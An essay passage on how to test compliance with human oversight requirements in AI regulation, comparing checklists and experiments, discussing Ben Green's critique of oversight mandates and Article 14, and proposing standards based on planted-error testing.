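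*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists with experiments. Checklists are cheap, but oversight that doesn't work may still pass one. Experiments provide real evidence, but they need time, money and expertise that small companies may lack, and results from one workplace may not apply to another. The paper suggests combining the two, for example by running an experiment when a checklist doesn't give a clear answer.

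That would save money, but a checklist can give a clear answer that is wrong. It would be safer to use the checklist to rule out oversight that can't work, such as a reviewer with no power to intervene, and then base the amount of testing on how much harm a missed error could do. Small companies that use the same hiring tool could share the cost of one study and each run a small check with their own staff.

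In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which first appeared in 2021, Ben Green criticized oversight mandates because requiring someone to oversee an algorithm doesn't ensure that the person can do it. Mitchell and colleagues cite Green when they argue that governance frameworks list what overseers must do but include little about whether they realistically can. Gaube and colleagues cite the same work to support the point that effective oversight is sometimes not humanly possible. If that is true of a particular system, giving its overseers more training won't make it compliant in any useful sense.

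Article 14 is open to this criticism because it doesn't specify how many cases an overseer has to review or how much time they have for each. But it requires *effective* oversight, which gives regulators a basis for asking for evidence. Langer and colleagues cite Green's work to support testing whether oversight reduces risk in the setting where people will use the system. They also warn that without concrete standards, companies could defend almost any arrangement as compliant.

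The standards that will guide compliance were still in development in 2025. A useful standard could require companies to report the share of planted errors that get past the whole system, how they chose those errors and when they last repeated the test. It should also cover what happens after a poor result, when the company may need to add reviewers, reduce the AI's permissions or stop using it for that task.
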